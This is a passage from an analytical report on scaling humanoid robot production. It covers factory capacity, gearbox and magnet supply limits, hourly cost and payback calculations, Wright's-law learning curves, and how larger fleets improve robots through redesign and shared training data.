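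UBTech's new plant in Liuzhou, in southern China, is closer in size to BotQ. TechRadar's *China’s UBTech opens world-first factory that builds a humanoid robot* gives its capacity as 10,000 robots a year, or one every ten minutes, and its area as 14,000 square metres. The plant builds the Walker S and Cruzr series and uses some of the company's robots to unload materials.

UBTech's plant can finish a robot every ten minutes. Each robot takes much longer than that to build, but many are on the line at once. Finishing 10,000 robots at that rate would take 1,667 hours, which is less than a year of single eight-hour shifts, so the two stated figures are compatible. Both are measures of the plant's capacity, not of how many robots UBTech has built there or sold.

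A robot factory's output can be far below its capacity. RoboFab, Agility Robotics' factory in the United States, has a stated target of 10,000 robots a year, but Denain and Rivière estimate that it makes between 150 and 500.

| Plant | Stated capacity per year | Known or estimated output |
|---|---|---|
| Figure, BotQ | 12,000 | About 1,240 a year between April and November 2026 |
| Tesla, Fremont | 1,000,000 | Undisclosed; production announced in October 2026 |
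| UBTech, Liuzhou | 10,000 | Undisclosed |
| Agility, RoboFab | 10,000 | 150–500 a year |

### Gears, screws and motors

An electric motor of a size that fits in a robot's arm spins fast but turns weakly. A reducer, a precision gearbox, exchanges speed for strength. If its ratio is *R* and its efficiency is η, then

output torque = *R* × η × motor torque, and output speed = motor speed / *R*

A motor that produces 1 newton-metre of torque at 3,000 turns a minute delivers 40 newton-metres at 60 turns a minute through a 50:1 reducer that is 80% efficient. Holding a 10-kilogram crate half a metre in front of the shoulders takes 49 newton-metres, or about 25 for each arm, plus the torque needed to support the arms' own weight.

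Ordinary gears are cheap and plentiful, but they have some free play, which the length of the arm magnifies. A twelfth of a degree of play at the shoulder moves a hand 70 centimetres away by about a millimetre. Robots therefore use three main types of precision reducer:

- In a planetary reducer, small gears circle a central one inside a toothed ring. It suits joints that bear a lot of weight, such as the hips.
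- In a cycloidal reducer, an off-centre shaft rolls a lobed disc around a ring of pins. Many lobes share the load, so it withstands shocks. Humanoid makers often use it in the elbow.
- In a strain wave reducer, an oval plug bends a thin toothed cup against a rigid ring that has slightly more teeth. If the cup has 100 teeth and the ring 102, each turn of the plug moves the cup back by two teeth, which gives a ratio of 50:1 in a very compact unit. It fits wrists and fingers.

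Some joints push instead of turning, like a muscle pulling on a bone. A screw converts the motor's rotation into this straight movement. The push is

force = 2πη × torque / *L*

where *L* is how far the nut advances in one turn. A torque of 2 newton-metres with an advance of 5 millimetres and 80% efficiency produces about 2,000 newtons, roughly the weight of 200 kilograms. In a planetary roller screw, threaded rollers between the screw and the nut spread that load over many points of contact, so it lasts longer under heavy force than a plain screw. The threads are hard steel and need slow, accurate grinding.

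### How many humanoids the parts could support

Denain and Rivière estimated how many humanoids the world could build each year with its existing output of each component. If the world makes *S* units of a part each year and each robot needs *m*, the ceiling for that part is *S* / *m* robots a year. The lowest ceiling limits production, and Musk made the same point about the scarcest part.

| Component | Humanoids per year that current output could supply |
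|---|---|
| Planetary reducers | 500,000 |
| Cycloidal reducers | 500,000 |
| Strain wave reducers | 1,000,000 |
| Torque sensors | 1,250,000 |
| High-resolution encoders | 1,250,000 |
| Planetary roller screws | 1,500,000 |
| Ball screws; lead screws | 2,500,000 each |
| Motion controllers | 3,750,000 |
| Servo motors | 4,545,000 |

The first row is calculated from about 3 million planetary reducers a year at six per robot, and the second from about 2 million cycloidal reducers at four per robot. Cameras, bearings, batteries and wiring are far from running short. For example, a million humanoids would use less than 0.1% of the world's cameras.

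The ceiling of 500,000 is about 30 times the number of humanoids built worldwide in 2025. Reaching it would require every reducer to go to humanoids, which can't happen while other buyers need them. The ceiling for four-legged robots implies that each uses four planetary reducers, so the 81,000 made in 2025 used about 324,000, or over a tenth of the supply. Factory arms use the other two types, cycloidal and strain wave. If each of the roughly 600,000 industrial robots installed in 2025 had six joints with a precision reducer in each, together they used 3.6 million, about a quarter of the world's output of those two types.

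Other assumptions may make the ceiling too low. Denain and Rivière think their figures for screws, motors and sensors are probably underestimates, because manufacturers publish little. The calculation also assumes a fixed design, but an engineer who can't get enough planetary reducers may be able to use a strain wave unit in some joints, or a larger motor that needs less gearing. A shortage would raise costs and force redesigns well before it stopped production.

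Reducers do not limit the industry yet. Counterpoint's count for the first nine months of 2026 works out to about 51,000 humanoids a year, a tenth of what current reducer output could supply. Tesla's Fremont line, however, is designed to build a million robots a year. At six planetary reducers per robot, it would need 6 million, twice the current world output, so it can't reach its design rate by buying from existing capacity. Tesla would have to make its own reducers, pay suppliers to expand, or use a design that needs fewer of them.

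The supply of reducers can grow because factories can make them without a clean room and to an accuracy of micrometres, whereas computer chips need nanometres. Denain and Rivière regard a doubling of output by 2028 and a fourfold rise by 2030 as reasonable minimums, in line with suppliers' existing plans. They consider a 10- to 30-fold increase plausible if demand surges.

On the lower path, output doubles roughly every two years, but humanoid production has recently doubled every six months. At that rate, production would grow from 16,000 a year to about 500,000 in two and a half years. The trend started from very small numbers and may well slow down, but if it doesn't, doubling the supply of reducers would delay the shortage by only six months.

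### Why hands are the hardest part

Denain and Rivière base their calculation on a low- to mid-range robot without very dexterous hands. They put the current Optimus at roughly 50 actuators per hand and estimate that the number of reducers per robot could triple or more if much of the industry builds hands that complex. Figure is also moving toward more complex hands, and Koetsier reports that its new one has more actuators than an entire robot.

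The parts counts behind the ceilings imply about 22 reducers per robot, 12 of them strain wave units. Tripling the total would add 44. If all 44 were strain wave units, each robot would need about 56 of them, and the current output of 12 million would be enough for only about 214,000 robots a year. Even that figure may be too high, because finger reducers are much smaller than those in other joints, and the factories that make today's strain wave gears may not be equipped to produce them.

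Small gears are also weak. A gear half the size in every dimension can carry about an eighth of the torque, because its teeth have a quarter of the cross-section and act at half the distance from the centre. A fingertip that presses with 20 newtons, eight centimetres from the knuckle, puts 1.6 newton-metres of torque on that joint. If the last gear has a radius of 4 millimetres, its teeth must withstand 400 newtons, and more when the hand knocks against something.

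Some designers avoid this by putting the motors in the forearm, where larger motors and gears fit, and pulling the fingers with cables, like tendons. But the cables stretch and rub, and they add many small parts that somebody has to thread and adjust.

According to Lambert, Musk says the outside of a robot's fingers must be soft enough to handle delicate objects and still survive constant wear, although it cannot heal as human skin does. Replaceable fingertips could partly solve this problem but would require more maintenance.

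Many jobs may not need a complex hand. Denain and Rivière expect the first large markets to be in logistics, warehouses and light manufacturing, and note that Physical Intelligence's software has done precise work with simple grippers. Humanoids in factories today mostly load and carry, which supports their view. But the Siemens team, using two-finger grippers, had to give up curling the bag. A maker that leaves out the complex hand can build more robots sooner, but people may still have to do the assembly work.

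### Suppliers in China and controls on magnets

Japanese companies, notably Harmonic Drive Systems and Nabtesco, long dominated precision reducers. Chinese competitors are now taking business from them by accepting lower margins and investing heavily, much as Chinese firms did in solar panels and car batteries. Denain and Rivière also stress that component suppliers, robot makers and their customers in China often work in the same industrial clusters. The largest of these are around the Yangtze and Pearl River deltas.

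Robot makers save time on every design change when their suppliers are nearby. Suppose a supplier needs two weeks to make and test a new version of a gear. Five versions take about ten weeks if the robot maker is across town, but 15 if shipping and customs add a week to each. An engineer can also visit a nearby supplier the same afternoon to see why a gear failed.

Clusters make supply less secure for robot makers outside them. A robot maker in America or Europe can design its own actuators, as Figure does, and still depend on China for the magnets in the motors. China makes roughly nine tenths of the world's rare-earth magnets, most of which are an alloy of neodymium, iron and boron.

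Replacing them with a different kind of magnet would make the robot heavier. A motor's turning force, or torque, is proportional to the magnetic field multiplied by the current in its copper windings. Ferrite magnets, the common cheap alternative, produce roughly a third of the field, so the same motor would need roughly three times the current for the same torque. Because heat in the windings rises with the square of the current, it would produce roughly nine times as much heat. Designers would have to use a much bigger motor, and a heavier motor in the elbow needs a stronger one in the shoulder to lift it.

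In April 2025 China began to require export licences for seven rare earths and for magnets that contain some of them. The list includes dysprosium and terbium, which manufacturers add to help magnets keep their strength when the motor gets hot. Musk said that month the controls had affected Optimus, and that China wanted assurances that Tesla would not use the magnets for military purposes. China announced much broader rules in October and suspended them for a year in November, after talks with the United States, but kept the April licensing system.

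Getting permission to export magnets is a bigger problem than the quantity available, because a robot maker that can't get a licence has no motors. Analysts commonly assume 2 to 4 kilograms of magnets per humanoid. Even at 4 kilograms, a million robots would need 4,000 tonnes, which is less than 2% of the well over 200,000 tonnes produced worldwide each year.

Other countries are building their own supply. In July 2025, the American company MP Materials announced that it would raise its magnet capacity to 10,000 tonnes a year with support from the US Defense Department. A new plant is due to start up in 2028. That capacity would be enough for 2.5 million humanoids a year at 4 kilograms of magnets each, although makers of cars, weapons and wind turbines will want the same magnets.

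### How long a new factory takes

Even when the parts are available, companies still have to build the factories that assemble them into robots. Tesla's car plant in Shanghai went from groundbreaking to trial production in eight months. Denain and Rivière use that timeline as a guide because assembling cars is mechanically closer to assembling humanoids than most other work is.

| Route | Time before production starts |
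|---|---|
| New factory in China, with plenty of money and urgent demand | 6–9 months |
| New factory in China, usual case | 10–12 months |
| New factory in most Western countries | 2 years or more |
| Converting a car plant in the United States | 6–10 months |

Converting car plants can remove most of the Western disadvantage. Ford, for example, took eight to ten months to convert its plant in Louisville, Kentucky, from petrol to electric vehicles. Tesla's new line at Fremont also fits that range. Musk announced early in 2026 that the company would stop making the Model S and Model X, and robot production was under way by October. However, suitable car plants are limited, and their owners may want to keep building cars.

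Floor space gives a rough check on the companies' plans. Denain and Rivière reduced RoboFab's target by 40% to be cautious and calculated that it would make about 0.09 humanoids per square foot per year. Car plants produce about 0.1 vehicles per square foot per year. UBTech's stated capacity in Liuzhou works out at 0.07, so that plant does not seem too small to make 10,000 robots a year.

Tesla's plan looks much more ambitious by this measure. At 0.09 per square foot, a million robots a year would need about 11 million square feet, around twice the floor area of the Fremont plant. Tesla may be able to pack its line more tightly, because a humanoid is far smaller than a car and suppliers can make many of the modules elsewhere. RoboFab's target is also a weak basis for a general rule, because the plant has never come near it. Even so, Tesla would need to build several times more robots per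 square foot than either RoboFab's target or an ordinary car plant would suggest.

Finding workers is a smaller obstacle. Denain and Rivière estimate that plants for 10 million humanoids a year would need about 40,000 people to build them and between 40,000 and 120,000 to run them. Most of the jobs don't require advanced skills, so companies could train people during construction. Engineers who can find the cause of a rare fault are harder to train in a year, and every new line needs them while it ramps up production.

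## What an hour of robot work costs and how volume lowers it

A factory manager considering a robot usually compares it with the worker who does the job now. The cost of a human-equivalent hour, meaning the work one person does in an hour, is more useful for this comparison than the purchase price alone, because a robot may run for one shift a day or three, need help from people, and take twice as long over each task.

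### The cost of a human-equivalent hour

This cost is

*H* = [(*P* + *I*) / (*Lh*) + *M* / *h* + *e* + *k* + *w* / *n*] / *r*

Here *P* is the purchase price, *I* the cost of integration, *L* the robot's working life in years and *h* the hours it works each year. *M* is the yearly cost of maintenance and software, and *e* and *k* are the hourly costs of electricity and computing. A supervisor who costs *w* an hour looks after *n* robots. The terms in square brackets add up to the cost of running the robot for an hour. Dividing by *r*, the robot's pace relative to a person's, gives the cost of a human-equivalent hour. Only work done correctly counts towards *r*, so failures, waiting and slow movement all lower it.

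Agility published the planned prices for its Digit 5 robot in a filing before it joined the stock market in November 2026. *Agility Robotics reports $1.8M revenue ahead of humanoid SPAC* (Crowe, 2026) lists about $200,000 for the robot, $20,000 for deployment and $36,000 a year for software and maintenance. Over the five-year life that Agility assumes, the total is $400,000.

Agility has not published how many crates Digit moves in an hour. *Does a robot cost $2 or $35 an hour?* (Minevich, 2026) cites a JPMorgan estimate that it currently takes about two humanoids to match one worker, so the example assumes that Digit works at half a worker's pace. The example also assumes two eight-hour shifts on 250 days a year, or 4,000 hours, and one supervisor for every ten robots. The supervisor costs $30.50 an hour, Agility's figure for a worker with benefits.

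The second example is a cheap, mature robot that Benjamin Todd imagines in *How quickly could robots scale up?* It costs $10,000 and works around the clock for three years. Maintenance costs a third of the purchase price each year, and the robot uses 0.3 kilowatts of electricity at 10 cents a kilowatt-hour. Todd puts computing at up to $10 an hour at first, but expects that cost to fall by two-thirds every year, to about a cent an hour after six years. He leaves out deployment and supervision, so the table adds Agility's $20,000 deployment fee and the same supervisor.

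| Cost per hour of running | Digit 5 | Cheap mature robot |
|---|---|---|
| Purchase | $10.00 | $0.38 |
| Deployment | $1.00 | $0.76 |
| Maintenance and software | $9.00 | $0.38 |
| Electricity | $0.03 | $0.03 |
| Computing | Included in software | $0.01 |
| Supervision | $3.05 | $3.05 |
| Total | $23.08 | $4.61 |
| Pace relative to a person | 0.5 | 1 |
| **Cost per human-equivalent hour** | **$46.16** | **$4.61** |

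The purchase price is Digit's largest cost, at 43% of the total, followed closely by maintenance and software. But Digit's slow pace doubles the cost of a human-equivalent hour. If Digit worked as fast as a person, that hour would cost $23 at the robot's current price. If the price fell by three quarters to $50,000 and the pace stayed the same, the hour would still cost $31. A purchase price of $50,000 is the top of the range that humanoids must reach to compete with human labour, according to a McKinsey estimate cited by Black (2026) in *These Humanoid Robots Will Bring Clarity to All the Hype*.

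Supervision makes up two thirds of the cheap robot's hourly cost. Deployment is the next largest item, and the machine itself costs less than 40 cents an hour. If one person supervised 100 robots, the total would fall to about $1.87 an hour, and deployment would become the largest item. Todd's own items add up to 80 cents an hour, consistent with his conclusion that a humanoid will eventually cost less than a dollar an hour to run.

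His starting figure for computing costs already looks too high for factory work. Adamopoulos and colleagues ran 16 robots on each server GPU, so if a GPU rents for $3 an hour, computing costs about 19 cents an hour per robot.

A robot's working speed can rise much faster than its price falls. *一台人形机器人，到底要工作多久才能回本？* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site Huxiu, describes six robots from the Chinese company Robotera that sort parcels at a China Post centre in Shenzhen. They handled about 600 items an hour in the company's tests, but only about 100 when they arrived at the centre, where the light was dim and parcels came in awkward shapes. After half a year there, they reached about 1,200, as many as a skilled worker. If the hourly running cost stayed the same, sorting each parcel would cost a twelfth of what it did when they arrived. However, engineers had to work night shifts beside the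 robots to achieve this, and the company has not published the cost of their time.

### Comparing the published hourly rates

Agility told The Wall Street Journal that Digit costs $10 to $25 an hour, while an entry-level job at the Schaeffler factory pays $20 an hour, according to *Humanoid Robots Work Factory Floors*. By a rough calculation based on the filing, a purchased Digit 5 costs an average of $80,000 a year, so it must work 3,200 hours a year to cost $25 an hour. To cost $10 an hour, it would have to work 8,000 of the 8,760 hours in a year, slightly more than its charging breaks allow.

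Digit works two four-hour shifts a day at Schaeffler, or about 2,000 hours a year. At the Digit 5 price, each hour costs $40. Schaeffler has an earlier model and may pay less for it, but the cost seems unlikely to fall to the lower end of Agility's range when the robot works only eight hours a day.

A worker also costs an employer more than the $20 wage. Sankar (2026), in *Agility Robotics*, estimates that an American warehouse labourer who earns $18.38 an hour costs $24 to $28 with taxes and benefits, or when hired through a staffing agency. At the same mark-up, a worker in the Schaeffler job would cost $26 to $30 an hour. A purchased Digit working two shifts would therefore be competitive if it kept up with a person, but too expensive if it worked at half the pace.

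Customers can also rent the robot for $8,500 a month plus a $25,000 deployment fee. Renting costs $535,000 over five years, compared with $400,000 for a purchase, but a customer who rents doesn't bear the loss if the robot wears out early. Rojas (2026), in *A warehouse robot's sticker price promises $2 an hour of labor*, calculates that a rented Digit costs about $17 an hour if it works 120 hours a week and $51 if it works a single shift of 40 hours a week. It becomes cheaper than a worker who costs $30.50 an hour at about 68 hours a week, but again only if it works as fast as the worker.

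Roland Berger's *Humanoid robots 2026* (2026) projects a cost of $2 an hour, the lowest published figure. Minevich explains that this covers energy, software, networks and scheduled maintenance but excludes the cost of the robot itself. William Blair, an investment firm, expects operating costs below $10 an hour by the early 2030s.

| Estimate | Cost per robot hour | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Roland Berger | $2 | Projection, without the robot |
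| William Blair | Under $10 | Projection for the early 2030s |
| JPMorgan, cited by Minevich | $10–12 | Undisclosed |
| Agility, on Digit | $10–25 | Undisclosed |
| Rented Digit 5, 120 hours a week | $17 | Planned rental price |
| Early deployments, cited by Minevich | Over $35 | Reports from industry |
| Purchased Digit 5, 2,000 hours a year | $40 | Planned purchase price |
| Rented Digit 5, 40 hours a week | $51 | Planned rental price |

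The Digit 5 rates are costs per hour of running. If the robot works at half a person's pace, it costs twice as much to get the work a person does in an hour. Rental prices for other robots can look far lower. Fortune (2026) reports that 1X rents out a household humanoid for $499 a month, or about $3 an hour over 2,000 hours a year, but that figure doesn't account for how much housework the robot completes in that time.

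### How long a robot takes to pay for itself

A buyer may also ask how soon the savings will cover the initial expense. Leaving out supervision and electricity, the payback time in years is

*T* = (*P* + *I*) / (*rhW* − *M*)

where *W* is the hourly cost of the worker. Agility calculates about 1.1 years for Digit. As the Huxiu article points out, the company reached this by dividing only the $200,000 purchase price by the wages saved, and by assuming that the robot replaces a person for 120 hours a week.

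| Assumptions | Payback time |
|---|---|
| Agility's calculation | 1.1 years |
| With deployment, maintenance and software included | 1.4 years |
| The same, at half a person's pace | 3.7 years |
| Half a person's pace and 4,000 hours a year | 8.8 years |

In the last case the robot would wear out before it paid for itself. Even the five-year life is uncertain. In 2025 Agility wrote off $2.8 million on assets that were mostly robots at customers' sites. Sankar suspects these were older Digits retired early, although the company did not say. Roland Berger reports that advanced robotic hands last less than a year in heavy use, so a robot that needs dexterous hands could cost much more to maintain.

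No company has yet published the purchase cost, working hours, interventions and savings for the same installation, so buyers can't check the calculated payback times against a real case.

### Wright's law

Robots should become cheaper as companies build more of them. Wright's law, named after the aircraft engineer Theodore Wright, who described the pattern in 1936, is a common way to estimate by how much:

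*C*(*x*) = *C*(1) *x*^(−*b*)

*C*(*x*) is the cost of the *x*th unit, so *x* is cumulative output, the number of units built so far. Doubling *x* multiplies the cost by 2^(−*b*). If each doubling lowers the cost by 20%, then 2^(−*b*) = 0.8, and

*b* = −log₂ 0.8 ≈ 0.32

Todd applies this rate to a humanoid that costs $100,000 when the world makes 10,000 a year. A thousandfold increase in production is about ten doublings, so the cost falls to $100,000 × 0.8¹⁰, or about $10,700. He rounds this to $10,000, roughly the cost of making a car.

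He then suggests that the cost could fall further, to $1,000, because a humanoid needs only about a tenth of the material in a car. He doubles this to $2,000 because parts for fine movement may stay expensive. Weight is a weak guide to cost, though. A smartphone costs far more per kilogram than a car, and most of the cost of a precision gearbox comes from making it accurately.

Todd counts doublings of annual output, whereas Wright's law uses cumulative output. The two give the same answer if growth is steady. Suppose annual output has doubled every year to reach 10,000 robots. Cumulative output is then about 20,000 (10,000 + 5,000 + 2,500 and so on). After ten more years of doubling, annual output is about 10 million and cumulative output about 20 million, so both have grown about a thousandfold.

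Todd's method and Wright's law give different costs when the growth rate of output changes. If annual output jumped from 10,000 to 10 million robots in a single year, Todd's method would put the cost at about $10,700 immediately. Under Wright's law, the first robots of that year would still cost nearly $100,000, and the last would cost about $13,500 because the cumulative total would have doubled only nine times. A second year at the same output would lower the Wright's law cost to about $10,800.

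Slow growth has the opposite effect. At 30% a year, annual output would take 26 years to grow a thousandfold. By then cumulative output would have doubled 11 times, and a robot would cost about $8,400. Todd's figure of $10,700 is therefore reasonable for a thousandfold expansion, but when robots become that cheap depends heavily on how fast output grows.

Annual output affects some costs because a factory that makes more robots a year can spread the price of a mould or a test machine over more of them, even if its engineers have learned nothing new. Wright's law combines this effect with the gains from experience, and researchers can seldom separate the two in the data.

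### What humanoids, quadrupeds and arms have done so far

Chinese humanoid prices have fallen faster than Todd's rate would suggest. China Daily's *Humanoid robots enter mass market* (2026) gives Unitree's average price as about 593,000 yuan in 2023, 260,000 in 2024 and 167,000 in the first three quarters of 2025. At the June 2026 exchange rate, that is a fall from about $87,000 to $25,000. If prices fell 20% with each doubling of cumulative output, a drop that large would take 5.7 doublings.

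Much of the fall came from selling more small robots, which lowers the average price even if no single model becomes cheaper. Unitree's G1, a humanoid about 1.3 metres tall, was introduced in 2024 and costs $13,500, according to Fortune. Leju's Kuavo series, which includes the robots at Zhaofeng, may be a better guide to the price of industrial humanoids. Its average price fell by nearly 26% in 2025, to 308,100 yuan, or about $45,000.

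A $45,000 robot that works for 20,000 hours costs $2.27 an hour. The Kuavos at Zhaofeng work at about 40% of a person's pace, so the amount of work a person does in an hour costs about $5.70, before maintenance, integration or supervision. Chinese factory wages are well below American ones, so even this robot is not obviously cheaper than a worker in China.

Some list prices are now much lower. Astribot's industrial T1 starts at 89,900 yuan ($13,300), Unitree's R1 at 26,900 yuan ($4,000) and Noetix's small Bumi at 9,998 yuan ($1,500). Black reports that the Federal Communications Commission has put Chinese robots on its import ban list, so American factories may not be able to buy at these prices.

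Unitree makes cheap robots with little automation. Chen (2026), in *I Toured Unitree's Factory. I'm More Bullish on the West Than Ever*, saw mostly people operating old winding machines in the building that makes its motors. All of Unitree's machinery was worth about $1.7 million at the end of 2025, or some $50 for each of the nearly 32,000 robots it built that year. Making more than 90% of its core components itself probably saves the company more than automation does. More automation could still lower its costs, so its prices may be able to fall much further.

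Quadruped robots have also become much cheaper. Denain and Rivière report that Chinese makers undercut Boston Dynamics by more than 90% and that entry-level models cost about $1,600. These are different machines from different companies, so the price gap doesn't measure a learning rate.

Wright's law predicts that the cost of factory arms, a mature product, will fall slowly. Denain and Rivière estimate that arm production doubles about every eight years. If cumulative output grows at the same rate, a 20% fall in cost per doubling amounts to less than 3% a year. The cost of humanoids should fall faster only while their cumulative output keeps doubling quickly.

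### Parts costs with and without Chinese suppliers

Selling prices can also be misleading because a company may sell at a loss. Agility's cost of goods sold in 2025, for example, was two and a half times its sales. Estimates of the bill of materials, the total cost of a robot's parts, avoid this problem. But most of these estimates come from analysts, and the robots they describe vary widely.

McKinsey's *Turning humanoid supply chain constraints into billion-dollar wins* estimates that a humanoid robot typically costs $30,000 to $150,000, with actuators making up 40% to 60% of the cost. Bank of America Institute's *Physical AI, part 2* (2026) estimates $35,000 for a humanoid built in China in 2025 and $90,000 to $100,000 for robots at the pilot stage. Roland Berger estimates that a mature, full-size robot would cost $11,000, including $4,000 for the body's actuators.

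The parts for Tesla's Optimus Gen 2 cost about $46,000 with Chinese suppliers and $131,000 without them, according to an analysis cited in Robohorizon's *The Real Humanoid Robot War Is Fought in the Supply Chain* (2026). Trader Joe (2026), in *Humanoid Buy #2*, quotes almost identical figures and credits Morgan Stanley, so both sources are probably repeating the same estimate.

The higher cost is 2.8 times the lower one. If cost falls 20% with each doubling of output, a company that gave up Chinese parts would need to double its output nearly five times to return to the original cost. Roland Berger gives a similar premium, two to three times, for critical components affected by export controls.

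Forecasts of parts costs also imply learning rates. Bank of America expects the cost of a Chinese-built humanoid to fall from $35,000 to below $17,000 by 2030, while annual shipments rise from 20,000 to 1.2 million. Cumulative shipments would double about seven times, so the cost would fall by only about 10% per doubling. According to Sankar, Agility has a much more optimistic target of cutting its parts cost from $75,000 at 1,000 robots a year to $30,000 at 10,000, or 24% per doubling of annual output.

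### Why robot work may not follow the curve

Todd cites learning rates from 5% to 40% in other industries and chooses 20% as a middle value. Over ten doublings of cumulative production, a 5% rate lowers costs by about 40%, a 20% rate by about 89%, and a 40% rate by more than 99%.

| Fall per doubling | *b* | Cost after ten doublings, starting at $100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.07 | $59,900 |
| 10% | 0.15 | $34,900 |
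| 20% | 0.32 | $10,700 |
| 40% | 0.74 | $600 |

A single rate may not fit the whole robot. Cameras and batteries are already cheap because phones and cars use so many of them, and a few million humanoids would add little to the cumulative output of either. If half the cost of a $100,000 robot fell 20% with each doubling of output and the other half stayed the same, ten doublings would lower the total only to about $55,000.

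It is also hard to tell whether volume lowers cost or low cost raises volume. Suppose experience has no effect on cost, and a 1% price cut increases sales by about 3.1%. If the price then falls for another reason, such as cheaper magnets, sales will rise, and a graph of price against sales will have a slope of 1/3.1, or 0.32, which is the same slope a 20% learning rate would produce. Anyone who read the graph as Wright's law would wrongly conclude that building more robots had made them cheaper.

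Both effects probably operate, and each can hold the other back. McKinsey notes that suppliers don't invest in dedicated production lines while volumes are low, and customers don't order many robots while costs are high. Someone therefore has to pay for the early, expensive robots before volume brings savings. At Agility's launch parts cost of $150,000 per robot, the parts for 1,000 robots would cost $150 million. The company has an order for 1,000 robots worth about $300 million over three years, but the order depends on technical milestones, and the customer also receives rights to buy Agility's shares.

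The largest obstacle to cheap robot work is that integration and supervision costs don't fall just because more robots are built. If Agility gave Digit away, the other items in the first example would still cost $13 per operating hour, or $26 per human-equivalent hour at half a person's pace. Competition could lower some of that, since Agility charges $36,000 a year for software and maintenance that cost it only about $15,000. But an engineer needs about as long to adapt a packing station whether the world has built ten thousand robots or ten million. Engineering time per installation falls when firms install the same application many times, and supervision falls when robots need less help.

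Humanoid Guide's *IDTechEx forecasts humanoid robot costs will fall sharply by 2030* reports that the research firm IDTechEx also expects the average humanoid price to drop, from $114,700 in 2024 to $37,000 in 2030. The firm warns that the return on investment will not improve at the same pace.

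## How larger fleets and faster redesign improve robots

Building more robots can make them better as well as cheaper, through two feedback loops. In the hardware loop, a part fails in use, engineers find the cause and redesign the part, and the next batch of robots includes the new version. In the data loop, robots record their attempts at a job, people label or correct some of those attempts, and the developer retrains the policy and sends the update to the whole fleet. A redesigned part, by contrast, reaches only new robots unless a technician fits it to the old ones.

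### Redesigning the parts that fail

The forearm failed more often than any other part of Figure 02 at BMW's Spartanburg plant. Figure explains that the forearm had to move the wrist in three directions using motors in a tight space where heat built up. It also held a circuit board that passed messages between the robot's main computer and the wrist motors, and some of its cables moved with the wrist. Repeated bending eventually breaks copper strands and loosens connectors. If the wrist turned twice for each of the 90,000 parts loaded at BMW, the cables bent 180,000 times.

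For Figure 03, the engineers removed the board and the moving cables. Each motor controller in the wrist communicates directly with the main computer, which leaves fewer parts to fail and makes cooling simpler. Figure has not published the forearm's failure rate before or after the change, so the size of the improvement is unknown. The company retired its Figure 02 robots when the new model arrived, which is affordable with a small fleet of prototypes.

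Rare faults show up sooner in a larger fleet. If a fault occurs once in 10,000 hours of work, one robot working ten hours a day would have it after nearly three years on average. Among 350 robots, the number Figure had delivered by April 2026, it would occur about every three days. Figure reports that running more robots for longer exposed failures it had not seen at a smaller scale. Its service staff record each failure in the field, diagnostic software helps find the cause, and the hardware engineers use the results for revisions and recalls.

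Wear is different, because it depends on how long each robot has worked. If a gear wears out after 3,000 hours, a robot working 20 hours a day will wear it out in 150 days, whether the company owns ten robots or 10,000. Meanwhile, the factory keeps building robots with the same gear. 第一财经 cites media reports that Tesla asked suppliers to be ready to make parts for 2,000 to 2,500 Optimus robots a week by the end of 2026. At 2,000 a week, Tesla would build about 43,000 robots in those 150 days. If replacing the gear took two hours, refitting them all would take about 43 technicians a year. Running a few robots hard before raising production is much cheaper.

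Robots also improve faster when their maker can revise the hardware more quickly. A company that needs eight weeks for each revision can make six in a year, and one that needs twelve weeks can make four. If every revision removes 30% of the remaining failures, the first company ends the year with 12% of its original failure rate and the second with 24%.

Nearby suppliers speed up redesign because each new version of a part spends less time in shipping. Making parts in-house, as Figure does with its most important modules, also removes the need to agree a price for each change or wait for a place in a supplier's schedule. Musk says that almost every part of Optimus is new and has no existing supply chain, so Tesla has to do much of the work itself. Tesla designs all the robot's power electronics and circuit boards, although outside firms manufacture them, and it plans to make more of the next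 version in-house. Neither nearby suppliers nor in-house production removes the time needed to alter a steel mould or test how long a new gear lasts.

### How a fleet learns from its own attempts

*SOP* (2026), a study from AgiBot, describes a data loop that runs while the robots work:

1. Each robot follows the latest policy, and a person takes control if it is about to fail.
2. The robot uploads the recording at the end of each attempt.
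3. A server trains the policy on a mixture of new recordings and older demonstrations, with more weight on new recordings when the policy predicts them poorly.
4. The server sends out the updated policy, which usually arrives within seconds or tens of seconds. Robots change over between attempts, so the policy never changes in the middle of a movement.

After three hours, the success rate was 80.5% with one robot and 92.5% with four. The time needed to reach a given success rate fell nearly in proportion to the number of robots. That is encouraging, but four robots are too few to show what would happen with thousands.

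Human supervision may limit the benefit of larger fleets, because somebody has to watch each robot and take over in time. *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026) tested a similar method, in which people corrected the robots, on larger groups of AgiBot's G2. Beyond a certain group size, adding robots stopped helping on two tasks and lowered the success rate on a third. The researchers suggest that operators could not monitor and correct so many robots well enough.

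They then tried a method in which people make no further corrections and only mark each attempt as a success or failure and put the objects back. When an attempt fails, software takes about three seconds of recording from just before the end and searches the fleet's successful attempts for similar moments. The policy then trains more often on what the successful robots did at those moments.

In the longest of the five tasks, a robot puts a phone, case, charger, cable and manual into a box and closes it, which takes two to three minutes. The researchers ran 120 trials of each policy on two robots that had contributed no training data.

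| Training for phone packaging | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Before fleet learning | 79.2% |
| 16 robots, training on successes chosen at random | 64.2% |
| 16 robots, using failures to choose the successes | 86.7% |
| 96 robots, using failures to choose the successes | 98.3% |
| People operating the robot remotely | 75.0% |

With 16 robots, training on random successes made the policy worse, while using the failures to choose examples made it better. Data from a fleet therefore doesn't automatically improve a policy, and a small fleet may not provide enough of it. With only eight robots, even the better method lowered the success rate on this task and on assembling a stool.

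Increasing the fleet from 16 robots to 96 reduced failures in 120 trials from 16 to two. Each robot collected data for the same length of time, so the larger fleet collected six times as much data. The experiment can't show whether 16 robots running six times as long would have done as well.

The 96-robot fleet had a fault every 22 minutes on average. It lost only 1.3% of robot time, because the other robots kept working while the software restarted the failed one. At the same rate per robot, a fleet of 10,000 would have a fault every 13 seconds, so a system that stopped all the robots at each fault could hardly run.

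### What 10,000 robots would record

If 10,000 robots each work 20 hours a day, they record 200,000 hours of data daily. That is twice the roughly 100,000 hours used to train the VLA *Xiaomi-Robotics-1* (2026), and 20,000 times the 10 hours that the Siemens team recorded at Erlangen.

This is also more data than current systems can easily use. *GEN-0 / Embodied Foundation Models That Scale with Physical Interaction*, from the American robotics company Generalist AI, describes a training system that can take in 6.85 years of recordings a day, or about 60,000 hours. That is less than a third of what the 10,000 robots would produce, so their owner would have to choose which recordings to keep.

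Most of the attempts a large robot fleet makes would be of little use for training. A fleet that makes 24 million 30-second attempts a day, with a 99.9% success rate, fails 24,000 times. Training changes a policy most where its predictions are wrong. Another success of a familiar kind matches what the policy already predicts, so training on it changes the policy very little.

Information theory gives a rough measure of the difference. The information in a result that has probability *p* is

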